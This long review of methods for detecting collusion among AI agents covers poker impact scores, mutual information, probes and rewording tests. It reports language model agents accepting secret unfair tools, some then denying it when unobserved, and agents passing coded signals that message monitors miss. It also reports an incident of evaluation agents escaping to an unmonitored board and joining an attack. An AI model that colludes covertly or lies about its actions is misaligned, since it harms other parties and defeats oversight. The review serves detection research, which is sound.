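| Effect on A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| Effect on B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| Effect on C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

(The paper prints +2 for C's effect on A, but its totals and scores only work with +1.)

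The actions of A and B took 12 away from C, but the winnings give no reason to suspect them, since C won 30 while A and B both lost. C still won because it was lucky in the cards, which were worth 45 to it.

Mazrooei and colleagues calculate two scores for each pair of players. The total impact score adds up the pair's effects on themselves and each other. For A and B it is

−3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = +12.

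Each column adds up to zero because the game is zero-sum, so with three players the total impact score always equals the amount the third player loses because of the pair's actions.

The marginal impact score measures how much better two players treat each other than they treat everyone else. A's actions helped B by 8 and harmed C by 5, a difference of 13. B's actions helped A by 13 and harmed C by 7, a difference of 20. Adding these gives A and B a score of +33. With more than three players, the comparison is with the average effect on all the others. The pair A and C scores −10 on total impact and −14 on marginal impact, and the pair B and C scores −14 and −19, so A and B have the highest score on both measures.

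### Results with fourteen kinds of agent

The test used the fourteen kinds of poker agent described earlier, seven strong and seven weak. The weak agents sort their possible hands into far fewer groups than the strong ones do, with 25 rather than 3,700 in the second betting round. One strong pair and one weak pair were real colluders, trained with λ = 0.9, that colluded whenever they met. The test included the accidental colluders, which always favour the neighbour on one side, to check whether the method would mistake them for real ones.

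Every possible trio of agents played a million hands, for a total of 364 matches. Each of the 91 pairs received its average score from the 12 matches that included both agents. Mazrooei and colleagues tried two value functions. Version A assumes that everyone plays like the strong normal agent, and version B uses a strategy of intermediate quality. They also repeated version B with only 100,000 hands per trio. The scores are in mbb/g.

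| Pair | Total, A | Marginal, A | Total, B | Marginal, B | Total, B, fewer hands | Marginal, B, fewer hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong colluders | 100.56 | 109.20 | 88.96 | 110.73 | 87.67 | 73.01 |
| Weak colluders | 38.58 | 45.43 | 30.64 | 41.65 | 31.41 | 29.60 |
| A strong and a weak agent that both favour the player on their right | 37.52 | 119.57 | 34.82 | 123.85 | 36.64 | 39.20 |
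| Two strong agents, one favouring its left and one its right | 34.93 | 21.95 | 36.61 | 35.32 | 38.45 | 20.85 |
| Highest score of any other pair | 9.17 | 5.36 | 13.31 | 13.96 | 14.16 | 4.27 |

Both scores clearly separate the top four pairs from the other 87. Detecting the weak colluders is more impressive, because they lost about 12 mbb/g on average, so a search for suspicious winners would have missed them.

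However, the method doesn't reliably separate real colluders from accidental ones. Version A's total impact score ranked the two real pairs highest, but the weak colluders were only 1.06 mbb/g ahead of an accidental pair, and each score is uncertain by about ±15. That accidental pair ranked first on marginal impact.

Some accidental pairs should score highly. When an agent that favours its left sits to the right of one that favours its right, each favours the other, and for those hands they play like partners. It is harder to explain the high marginal score of two agents that both favour the player on their right. In any three-player seating order, one favours the other, which favours the third player, so the two effects should roughly cancel when the seats rotate.

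That pair's marginal score also fell from 124 to 39 when only a tenth of the hands were used. The uncertainty with that much data should be about ±47, so chance would not normally produce a fall of 85. The total impact score changed by no more than 2 for any of the four pairs. The marginal score therefore seems less dependable than the total impact score when data is limited.

Mazrooei and colleagues defend using 100,000 hands per match by citing a study in which professional online players often played more than 400,000 hands a year. But each pair's score came from 12 matches, or 1.2 million hands with both agents at the table. At 400,000 hands a year, two human partners would have to play every hand at the same table for three years to produce that much evidence.

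### What a high score can mean

Mazrooei and colleagues describe their method as screening. Investigators can use high scores to decide which pairs to examine first, but a high score doesn't establish that a pair colluded.

Skill alone can also raise the total impact score. In version B, the strong normal agent and the strong defensive agent scored 13.3 together, the highest score outside the top four pairs. A colluding pair that took only an extra 10 mbb/g from its opponents would be hard to distinguish from two good players. The marginal score partly corrects for this, since a skilled player who isn't colluding should harm both opponents.

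The colluders in this test were also unusually well suited to the detector. Mazrooei and colleagues knew of no suitable set of human games with known colluders, so they trained their own. They rewarded these agents for the pair's joint gain, which is much the same thing as the total impact score measures. Agents that began to collude during ordinary self-play might gain less from it or divide the gain differently, and nobody has tested the method on such agents.

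The same problem affects detectors that use the internal states of language models. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) adds a control group of agents that receive the same instruction to collude but refuse. Without such a group, a detector may be responding only to the instruction rather than to collusion.

The choice of value function matters even more for agents trained by self-play. If an investigator estimates the values using the agents' own strategy, the value of a position is the average of the values after each possible action, weighted by how often the agents choose it. The changes in value at each decision therefore average out to zero, and so does every entry in the collusion table, apart from random variation. This would happen even if the agents in two seats had learned to harm the player in the third. To detect this behavior, the investigator needs a value function based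 on a strategy that doesn't include it.

### Measuring whether two players' actions are linked

Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, measure how far one player's actions predict another's. Their measure is mutual information, which depends on a quantity called entropy. The entropy of an action *X* is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*),

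where *p*(*x*) is the probability of each possible choice *x*. It measures in bits how uncertain the action is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an action that never varies has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one action reduces the uncertainty about the other:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*).

In the two-table game, Anna and Ben's choices share 1 bit if they toss one coin together and none if they toss separate coins.

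Rock-paper-scissors has three moves, so a move picked at random has an entropy of 1.58 bits. Suppose Anna picks her moves this way. If Ben follows a secret plan to play the same move as her in every round, the mutual information between their moves is also 1.58 bits. If he follows the plan in half of the rounds and otherwise picks at random, it falls to 0.33 bits.

Bonjour and colleagues report that mutual information between players' actions is a good indicator of collusion and can detect varying levels of it in repeated rock-paper-scissors. They extended the method to poker, where players act in turn and can't see each other's cards, and found it effective there too. The measure can be applied to any game because it needs only the players' actions and no value function. But it doesn't show which players gained from the dependence between their actions.

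### Why innocent players' actions are linked

Competent poker players react to each other all the time. Suppose Anna raises half the time. Ben is careful, so he raises 10 per cent of the time after she has raised and 40 per cent of the time otherwise. The mutual information between their actions is 0.09 bits. If he instead supports her by raising 40 per cent of the time after her raises and 10 per cent otherwise, the mutual information is the same, because it doesn't depend on whether her raises make his more or less likely.

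Players can also act alike because they see the same information. If three of the shared cards are hearts, everyone without a heart may become more cautious at the same time. Two copies of the same program will react in the same way to whatever they both see, just as identical pricing programs can raise prices together because they have had identical results. A useful test would therefore compare how Ben responds to Anna with how he responds to Carl in the same situation.

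Small samples cause false alarms too. Two players who choose independently appear slightly linked in any limited record, because some combinations of moves come up more often than others by chance. In rock-paper-scissors, the simplest estimate of mutual information for such players averages about 0.03 bits after 100 rounds and about 0.3 after ten, which is close to the 0.33 bits for partners who follow a plan half the time. Poker has so many situations that even a long record may contain only a few examples of each.

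*The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) models learning agents playing a prisoner's dilemma and finds that they never come to prefer collusion if their actions are entirely uncorrelated. However, counting how often the agents choose the same action is not enough to identify collusion. The paper compares two records in which the agents' actions matched equally often, one competitive and the other collusive.

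A pair that has settled on a fixed plan may show no correlation. If Anna and Ben play top and left in every round because Carl always sits at the west table, neither choice varies, so the mutual information between their choices is zero.

### Hiding a pattern from someone with a longer memory

Partners without a secret coin can sometimes coordinate by using moves that their opponent has forgotten. Bavly and Peretz prove a limit on this for repeated games in which everyone sees every move but remembers only a certain number of recent rounds. If Anna and Ben remember at most *k* rounds and Carl remembers *m*, the average mutual information between their actions in each round, given what Carl remembers, is at most

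*I* ≤ *c* × *k*/*m*,

where *c* is proportional to the logarithm of the number of possible combinations of moves.

The two-table game has eight combinations. If all the players have long memories and Carl's is 100 times as long as his opponents', then by the theorem his opponents can hide at most about 0.06 bits of correlation per round. Carl can then keep his average loss to about 0.32, which is closer to the 0.25 he would lose if they flipped separate coins than to the 0.5 he would lose if they shared one.

 

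However, Peretz showed in 2013 that no fixed multiple is enough in every game. For any ratio between the memories, there is a game in which the pair can do almost as well as with a secret coin. In the two-table game, for example, partners who each remember *k* rounds can repeat a sequence of 2*k* coordinated moves. If Carl remembers fewer than 2*k* of their moves, he never sees the sequence start again, so each round looks to him like a new toss of a secret coin. He can record what he saw earlier by encoding it in his own moves, but this may lose him some rounds, and his opponents can see his moves too.

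An investigator with the complete record can take the full history and every player's cards into account. The remaining random choices of two players should then be independent unless they share a secret draw or a private channel. This is a strict test for secret coordination, but it would not flag Ben if he simply raised after every raise of Anna's, because bets that everyone can see would fully explain his raises.

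### Looking for punishment and unprofitable favours

When the threat of punishment holds collusion together, an agent must behave differently after its partner defects. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) calculates how large this change must be in a two-player game. It compares the probabilities of an agent's actions after the other player has cooperated with those after a defection. The total variation distance between them is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. If punishment sustains the cooperation, the distance is at least

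(1 − δ)Δ/(*r*_max − *r*_min),

where δ is the value of a reward in the next round relative to one now, Δ is the future reward that a defector loses through punishment, and the denominator is the range of possible payoffs.

In the prisoner's dilemma where two Q-learners learned to cooperate, payoffs ranged from 0 to 4 and δ was 0.6. One round of mutual defection lowers the defector's payoff by 2, so the distance must be at least 0.4 × 2/4 = 0.2. An agent playing win-stay, lose-shift goes from always cooperating to always defecting, a distance of 1.

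A large distance doesn't prove collusion, because players also change their behaviour for ordinary reasons. Partners who never defect leave no punishments in the record, but an investigator who can run the agents again can force a defection, as Frick did with the simulated sellers.

*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* proposes retraining one pricing algorithm while its competitors keep their strategies. The retrained algorithm learned a more profitable strategy only when the algorithms had been colluding. The paper also develops a version of the method that needs data from only one algorithm and uses the variety of prices that algorithm tries while learning.

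Retraining looks promising for detecting emergent collusion because it requires neither known colluders nor a model of how they behave. A researcher could freeze Anna's and Carl's strategies and retrain Ben to maximise his own winnings. If he had been making sacrifices for Anna, he should stop and win more. A bad player would also improve, so the researcher would have to check whether Anna's winnings fell and Carl's rose. Even then, the test could flag players who collude by accident. It would also fail to detect favours that don't reduce a player's own winnings, such as the extra bluffs from the second seat in Kuhn poker.

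### Games designed to expose partners

An investigator who can choose the game can create situations that reveal collusion. In *Deviate or Not*, Xu, Feng and Fang (2024) design games in which only members of a coalition would deviate from the moves the investigator proposes. In their directed prisoner's dilemma, Ben can do nothing, which leaves everyone with 0, or give up 1 so that Anna gains 2. The investigator proposes that he do nothing. If he and Anna share their rewards, he will deviate, because the pair gains 1 in total. Otherwise he will follow the proposal.

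Testing every pair separately would take a long time, so Xu and colleagues combine many of these dilemmas into one game. Suppose that, of four agents, 1 and 4 form one coalition and 2 and 3 another. In the first round, each agent can make a sacrifice for any agent with a lower number. Agents 3 and 4 do, so each must have a partner with a lower number. In the next round, both can make a sacrifice only for agent 1. Agent 4 does, so its partner is agent 1. Agent 3 doesn't, so its partner must be agent 2.

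With *n* agents, the same process of halving the list of possible partners finds every coalition in at most log₂ *n* + 2 rounds, or 12 rounds for 1,024 agents. An earlier method, which revealed only whether any agent would deviate, needed a number of rounds proportional to *n* log *n*.

Xu and colleagues also do this with auctions. They set a separate minimum price for each bidder. One bidder values the item at 1 but would have to pay at least 1, so buying it brings no profit. Another has no use for the item but could get it for nothing, so it has a reason to bid only if it can pass the item to a partner who wants it. The method takes up to (1 + log₂ *n*)(1 + *c*) + 1 rounds for *n* bidders, where *c* is the size of the largest coalition. With 1,024 bidders and coalitions of at most three, the maximum is 45 rounds.

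The method assumes that coalition members share their rewards fully, act rationally and don't react strategically to being tested. Xu and colleagues leave changing coalitions, noisy observations and agents that know about the test to future work.

A test that assumes agents fully share rewards may miss learned collusion. In the directed prisoner's dilemma, an agent with partner weight λ gains 2λ − 1 from the sacrifice, so it makes the sacrifice only if λ is above 0.5. The investigator could detect smaller weights by increasing the partner's gain. But a self-interested agent has a weight of zero and would never make the sacrifice in a single game, even if it had learned to cooperate with the same partner in repeated play. These games can therefore detect shared rewards but cannot detect emergent collusion.

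### Finding unusual pairs among thousands of players

Companies that run online games usually have few confirmed examples of collusion to learn from. *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games* (Greige, De Mesentier Silva and colleagues, 2022) studies a game in which 20 teams fight until only one is left. The game's designers had identified fewer than 100 colluders. The larger of the study's two data sets covered 173,603 players and 113,060 matches over three days.

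For each pair of opponents, the researchers looked at how close together they started, how close their teams finished in the rankings, whether they knew each other, and how many matches they had played together, including consecutive ones. Teammates started about 1,900 distance units apart on average and opponents about 31,400, but some opponents who had met in more than ten matches started as close together as teammates. In the larger data set, 469 pairs had played at least three matches as teammates and at least three as opponents.

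An algorithm called Isolation Forest then identifies unusual pairs. It repeatedly splits the data at random points and treats a pair as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest. The system only flags suspects for the game's designers to investigate. Greige and colleagues consider it better to miss some cheaters than to ban an innocent player.

Their own example shows how easily innocent players can come under suspicion. If all 20 teams are equally good, two particular teams will both finish in the top ten, one place apart, in 4.7 per cent of matches. The chance that this happens in exactly three out of five matches is about one in 1,060. But the larger data set contains 347,890 pairs of opponents, so if every pair had played five matches, about 330 would meet this condition by luck alone. Real teams also differ in skill, and two good teams will often finish near each other at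 the top.

In a prisoner's dilemma tournament, three programs misled investigators by appearing to help the leading entries, as the servants in Goodman's tournament helped their masters. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that the three programs had weaknesses, which the leading programs' error-correction routines had triggered by accident. The paper concludes that collusion is "essentially undetectable" when such simple triggers can exploit ordinary strategies.

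### How poker sites investigate

According to Mazrooei's 2012 thesis, which cites PokerStars, poker sites ask players to report suspicious behaviour and use software to alert security staff to unusual patterns of play specified in advance. Experts then examine the hands that the suspects played. This review takes a lot of time when there are many players, and the software can find only the patterns it was programmed to detect.

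When one owner programs several poker bots to help each other, the collusion is instructed, not emergent. If the bots also share their cards, they are cheating. *Quantifying the Benefit of Card Sharing in Poker*, a thesis on the poker variant Pot Limit Omaha, calls secret cooperation an ongoing issue in online play and says the resulting changes in play are often subtle and hard to recognise.

Card sharing leaves one trace that legal collusion lacks. A site that stores every hand can check whether a player's bets vary with a suspected partner's hidden cards when the player's own cards and the previous betting are the same. The bets shouldn't vary this way if the player knows only what the rules allow.

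## Language model agents with private channels, and tests that reveal collusion

Language model agents can write to each other, whereas poker programs can usually only bet. In several experiments from 2026, researchers gave two agents a channel that the others couldn't see. The agents were general-purpose models, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude, that received the rules in a prompt instead of learning the game by self-play. In most of the experiments, the researchers also offered them a way to collude or told them to do it. The results are therefore good evidence of what such agents do with an opportunity to collude, but weak evidence on whether self-interested training produces collusion.

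### An unfair offer in Liar's Bar

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) had four agents play Liar's Bar, a card game about bluffing. Each round has a target card, such as the queen. Every player receives two target cards, two other cards and a joker, which counts as a target. On each turn, a player puts one to three cards face down and claims that they are all targets. Only the next player may challenge the claim. If it was a bluff, the bluffer pulls the trigger of an imaginary revolver with one bullet in six chambers, and if it was true, the challenger does. The game continues until one player is left.

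The researchers offered agents one of two secret tools. One was a private channel for messages between two partners. The other gave both partners hints to challenge the other players and not each other, even if they suspected each other of bluffing. An agent that accepted a tool chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. The standard offer explicitly described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players.

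Partners who follow the hints are colluding on instruction, while those who use the channel to tell each other their cards are cheating in the sense used here. The decision to accept a tool fits none of the four cases described at the start, because nobody ordered the agents to accept but the researchers supplied the idea and the means.

Of the twelve models in the main study, ten accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time under the standard offer. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused. Zeng and Rudzicz then described the same tools in neutral words, without mentioning unfairness or fighting other players. They later repeated both offers with four newer models. The table shows the percentage of offers accepted.

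| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, called unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of the first twelve models | 100 | 100 | 98–100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 58 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 100 | 28 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

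A model that refuses an unfair tool may thus accept the same tool when nobody calls it unfair. In control tests, Qwen2.5-72B always accepted useful tools that were open to all players, so it did distinguish fair offers from unfair ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the fair tools too. Both models accepted harmless tools described in neutral wording at most 37 per cent of the time, so neither simply agreed to anything worded that way. Removing the instruction to maximise points cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints from 100 to 14 per cent, but it still always accepted the channel. Removing the instruction didn't change the answers of the eight open-weight models.

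Accepting a hint offer didn't always lead to an alliance. When GPT-4.1 accepted one, it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97 per cent of the time, and Claude always declined. Only 3 per cent of GPT-4.1's hint offers produced a working partnership.

Some newer models also responded to the mention of an observer. Claude Sonnet 5 refused every tool once the prompt mentioned an outside evaluator, even one who could not see its decision. The researchers then asked agents that had accepted a tool under neutral wording whether they had accepted it. The agents almost always admitted it if the observer could check the record. If the observer would see only their answer, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied it, the two GPT models sometimes denied it, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Because agents may answer falsely, an investigator needs the system's own log of what they accepted.

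### Where the extra points came from

Zeng and Rudzicz measured the effect on play using four small open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models played sequences of 50 games and were offered the tools at game 20. With the private channel, the colluders' average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points per game. The other players averaged 3.06, compared with 3.89 in games without a tool. Of 1,869 secret messages, about 80 per cent shared cards and about 74 per cent contained a promise not to challenge the partner.

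The colluders gained about 21 points while the others lost less than one. This was possible because Liar's Bar, unlike poker, isn't zero-sum, and most of the extra points came from the scoring rules.

Some of the gain may not come from collusion at all. A player earns 2 points for challenging a bluff, loses 1 for challenging a true claim and surviving, and earns 2 for letting a true claim pass. If a claim is a bluff with probability *p*, the average points are

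challenge: 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1,

let it pass: 2(1 − *p*).

Challenging scores more on average than letting the claim pass only if *p* is above 0.6. (This leaves out the revolver, which is a risk to the bluffer if the challenge succeeds and to the challenger if it fails.) The colluders themselves bluffed in about 44 per cent of their plays. If the other players bluffed about as often, a challenge scored 0.32 points on average and letting the claim pass scored 1.12. The agents challenged 97.6 per cent of the time without the channel and 30.7 per cent with it. This drop in challenges would have helped even a player with no partner.

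A direct check would be to advise a single player to challenge less and measure how much its score rises. The researchers did not do this with the fair tools, which they used only to measure acceptance.

In their other game, Cleanup, everyone sees the whole board. Players collect apples and can freeze a neighbour for five steps. The apples stop growing if nobody cleans the river. After two agents got a private channel, the outsiders' average score fell from 5.54 to 0.32. It is much less clear that the colluders benefited. Their average went from 6.79 to 5.87, a change that was not statistically significant, although their cumulative scores stayed above those in runs without a tool.

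### Private channels in cooperative work

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that are supposed to work together. In one task, agents divide up the tickets of a software project. Each agent may claim one ticket, which takes less effort if it suits the agent's skills, and the team loses points when two agents claim the same one. All agents talk on a public channel. The researchers picked two at random and gave them a private channel as well.

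They measure success by regret, here relative to the agent's best available choice given what everyone else did:

δᵢ = max *r*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ) − *r*ᵢ(actual choices),

where *r*ᵢ is agent *i*'s reward and the maximum runs over its own choices *x*ᵢ. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the coalition. Suppose Anna could have earned 1 more with another ticket, while Ben already had his best one. Carl could have earned 3 more and Dana 2 more. Anna and Ben's average regret is 0.5 and the others' is 2.5, so the pair's advantage is 2.

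The researchers compared this advantage with the result of runs without a private channel. In the unprompted condition, they gave two agents the channel without suggesting any use for it. In the prompted condition, they also told them they belonged to a secret coalition and had to maximise its joint reward, so any collusion there was instructed. Another language model scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

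| Change from runs without a private channel | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition gained an advantage | 57.89% (11 of 19) | 78.95% (15 of 19) |
| Models whose collusion score rose by at least 1 | 10.53% (2 of 19) | 78.95% (15 of 19) |

The figure of 57.89 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems, because it counts any increase, however small. If the channel had no effect and each model's result were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 of the 19 results would rise about a third of the time. At least 15 would rise only about 1 per cent of the time, so the prompted result is much harder to explain by chance.

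Nakamura and colleagues' own tests support the same conclusion. Averaged over the 19 models, the unprompted advantage rose by 0.31, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so they could not show that the channel helped the pair. The collusion score of the messages rose reliably, by 0.51. In a follow-up with 50 paired runs, the advantage of GPT-4.1-mini rose by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30), but the researchers chose this model because it had already shown a large effect, and they describe the result as exploratory.

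Even a reliable advantage for the pair would not show that the other agents were harmed, because the advantage also grows if the pair does better while the others do as well as before. A private channel may just help two agents avoid claiming the same ticket. In one published example from the unprompted runs, an agent tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicates. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

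Agents' messages often did not match their actions. Some pairs planned to collude but then made ordinary choices, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Kimi-K2's colluding agents, for instance, gained no significant advantage even when they chose first and had better options available. A coalition's power depended on its members' jobs. In a simulated hospital, coalitions succeeded more reliably if they included the agent that controlled shared supplies.

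### Coordination that nobody asked for

In some cases, language model agents have coordinated without being prompted to collude or given a tool for it. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated sellers came to keep prices high without any channel for explicit coordination, similar to results with Q-learners. In another simulation, agents competed for a small supply of cheap computing time, and two of them could end up moving each other forward in the queue while delaying the rest. Warnings against collusion often failed to stop such behaviour as long as it still benefited the agents.

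*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) cites a larger case from outside the simulated markets, a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated evaluation found an unmonitored message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems.

These agents were not instructed to collude, but their coordination is not emergent collusion in the sense used here, because a language model may already have learned about cartels and favours from its training text. An untrained poker network would have to learn from its own winnings that helping a partner increases them.

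### Rewording a message

Investigators can examine messages, but partners with a private code can write messages that look ordinary to everyone else. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, therefore tests how the partner reacts. If the wording of Anna's message contains a code, rewording it without changing its meaning should change what Ben does but should not affect someone who doesn't know the code.

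The test works on recorded games. The investigator takes the prompt that Ben received before a decision and runs it many times, both with Anna's original message and with a reworded one. The investigator then does the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of Ben's model in Ben's seat that has the public history but none of his private instructions or notes. For each of them, the reaction is the total variation distance between the two sets of actions,

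*D* = ½ Σ |*p*(*a*) − *p*′(*a*)|,

where *p*(*a*) is how often the agent takes action *a* after the original message and *p*′(*a*) how often after the reworded one. The score is Ben's average *D* minus the outsider's.

Suppose Ben lowers his price in 90 per cent of replies to the original message and 20 per cent of replies to the reworded one, and otherwise keeps it. His *D* is then 0.7. If the outsider lowers its price in 30 per cent of replies to the original and 35 per cent of replies to the reworded one, its *D* is 0.05, and the score is 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65. Agents vary their answers even when the message stays the same, so Denamganaï also measures this variation and subtracts it.

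The experiment used a simulated ten-hour market with three sellers and three buyers. All the agents were copies of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two sellers could share a private code, a bonus that depended on their combined profit, or both, and one of them could also announce its pricing plans openly. Denamganaï ran ten markets of each kind and replayed 40 decisions per row of the table.

| What the two sellers had | Score | 95% interval |
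|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 |
| Joint reward | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 |
| Joint reward and openly stated plans | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 |
| Joint reward and a private code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 |
| The same, with a stated plan that agreed with the code | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 |
| The same, with a stated plan that contradicted the code | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 |

The test clearly separated the markets with a code from those without one. Monitors that read only the messages did much worse. One that read the speaker's messages flagged none of the 50 markets. Another that read every seller's messages flagged nine of the ten markets without collusion, because ordinary sellers also talked about minimum prices. It flagged only six of the ten in which the pair used a code without stating a plan.

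However, a score near zero does not rule out collusion by the sellers. The pair in the second row had the same incentive to collude as Mazrooei's poker agents, and the test did not detect that incentive. The test would also miss a code that depends on what Anna chooses to say, since a faithful rewording keeps the meaning. A high score shows that Ben acts on hidden information in the wording, but it doesn't show that anyone loses money.

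The code came from the agents' instructions, and Anna's messages came from a script. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agents would invent a code, or that the test would still work against partners who expected it.

### Probes on the agents' internal activity

Investigators can also examine an agent's activations, the numbers that each layer of a language model's network produces as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect from these numbers whether the model is, for example, being deceptive. Using a probe requires access to the network, so probes suit open-weight models or a company's own agents.

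Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) applied probes to groups of agents in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. They trained the probes on one part of their benchmark, NARCBench, using examples from 50 committee discussions in which some agents may have secret instructions to work against the group's task. They then tested the probes on the other two parts, which are a set of six other kinds of task, such as sabotaged code reviews, and a team game of blackjack.

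In the blackjack scenario, one player counts cards and uses ordinary table talk to tell a partner whether the count is low, neutral or high, and the partner bets accordingly. Strong language models that read the transcripts could not distinguish these games from honest ones unless they saw examples of this type of signalling. When given examples from the committee discussions instead, Claude Sonnet identified 11 of 20 colluding games.

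The probes did far better. Researchers measure such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random colluding run scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On each of the four open-weight models tested, the best method had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00 on blackjack runs, although the probes were trained only on committee discussions.

A probe gives one score per agent, and the investigator has to combine these scores without knowing which agents might be colluding. Four agents can form 11 groups of two or more. One rule is to judge a run by its most suspicious group, and another is to average over all the groups. Rose and colleagues know of no rule that is best for every group size and signal strength, and none of the rules they tried was best on every task.

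The NARCBench colluders all had secret instructions, so the probes' success at blackjack doesn't mean they would detect emergent collusion. Rose and colleagues also tried their probes in other researchers' environments, where agents colluded without instructions, and the probes transferred only partially. In one of these environments, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes, so a monitor reading the transcripts would find very little. Rose and colleagues cite a later study of colluders who knew about the monitoring. The probes still ranked these agents well, but a fixed alarm threshold could miss many more of them.

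### Comparing agents without labelled examples

Molinari and Bettineschi propose J-PACT, a method that, unlike probes, doesn't need examples of known collusion to learn from. It looks for concepts that two agents share with each other but not with the rest of the group.

The method first translates each agent's activations into a short weighted list of words that the model is inclined to say at that point. Let *z*ᵢ be the share of agent *i*'s list that belongs to one word. For agents *i* and *j*, the common weight of that word is

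*g*ᵢⱼ = √(*z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ),

which is zero if either agent lacks it. J-PACT subtracts the average common weight between each of the two agents and each outsider, and sets any negative result to zero. Suppose the word "conceal" has a share of 0.09 for Anna, 0.04 for Ben and 0.01 each for Carl and Dana. Anna and Ben's common weight is 0.06. Anna's with Carl or Dana is 0.03, and Ben's is 0.02, so the average with outsiders is 0.025 and the result for the pair is 0.035. The method averages such results over words, layers and turns, and gives each run the score of its highest pair.

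The table compares J-PACT with the NARCBench probes, averaged over four open-weight models.

| Test | Probes (AUROC) | J-PACT (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Committee discussions | 0.993 | 0.921 |
| Six other kinds of task | 0.729 | 0.519 |
| Blackjack | 0.999 | 0.991 |

J-PACT comes close to the probes in two of the tests, but in the third it is barely better than guessing. Molinari and Bettineschi explain that the method assumes honest agents are interchangeable. In the six other tasks, agents have different jobs, and two honest agents with related jobs share concepts that the others lack. The method also had only one observation of each agent in those tasks, compared with seven in blackjack.

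The blackjack result is weak evidence about which method is better. A simple score based on collusion-related words in the agents' lists reached 1.000, so any of these methods can solve that test.

J-PACT can also narrow down which agents are colluding. With four agents, it divides the group into two pairs but does not identify which pair is colluding. The division was correct in 99 per cent of the runs in which it detected collusion.

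In other experiments from the same study, words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse were among the strongest in the activations of 86 of 100 colluders just before they replied in the committee discussions. The same was true of 33 of those 100 agents under honest instructions, so checking for these words alone would raise many false alarms. Looking for words that only one pair of agents shared worked better. The colluding pair shared such a word in 35 of 50 runs, and at least one pair did in 4 of 50 honest runs.

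In blackjack, the researchers also swapped the concepts "negative" and "hot" inside the receiving player's network. The receiver then interpreted 57 per cent of low counts as high, compared with 2 per cent before the swap. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect. The receiver therefore uses these internal concepts to decode its partner's signal.

### Agents that send no messages

Poker agents trained by reinforcement learning usually send no messages, so a monitor that reads conversations has nothing to examine. Colosseum's comparison of matched runs is the easiest of the methods described here to transfer to poker. Researchers could have the same agents play the same deals twice from the same seats, revealing the players' identities in only one of the two runs. A difference in Carl's losses would show the effect of recognition without the influence of lucky cards.

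For poker, Colosseum's measure of advantage would have to use the pair's joint winnings, as the total impact score of Mazrooei and colleagues does. When Ben raised to 40 with a seven and a two, he lost 30 chips more than he would have by folding. Colosseum's current measure would count that loss as regret and make the coalition look less successful, even though the raise helped Anna win.

Rewording has no direct equivalent in limit hold'em. If an investigator replaces Anna's raise with a call, the stakes change and any sensible player may react. But if the agents see names, the investigator could change who appears to have acted by replaying one of Ben's decisions with Anna's and Carl's names swapped and the seats, cards and bets unchanged. If Ben plays differently, he is responding to which player is which. He may still have an innocent reason, such as having learned that Carl bluffs more.

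The outsider in such a test is harder to create. Denamganaï deletes the private instructions and notes that contain the code, but a trained poker agent would store any convention in its network's weights. A fresh copy of Ben would have the same convention, which would shrink the difference between partner and outsider, so the outsider would have to come from a separate training run.

Probes could work on poker agents that use neural networks, but not on strategies stored as tables, as in much of the work with CFR. Agents trained with a partner weight of 0.9 could supply labelled examples of collusion, with agents trained with a weight of 0 as the comparison. The partial results outside NARCBench suggest that a probe that recognises agents rewarded for colluding might still miss emergent collusion.

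J-PACT depends on a vocabulary, which a poker network doesn't have. Researchers could compare the hidden layers of two copies directly, since copies of one network represent information the same way. But poker players hold different cards and act from different positions, so honest players are not interchangeable. Two honest players with strong hands would have similar internal states, just as agents with related jobs do.

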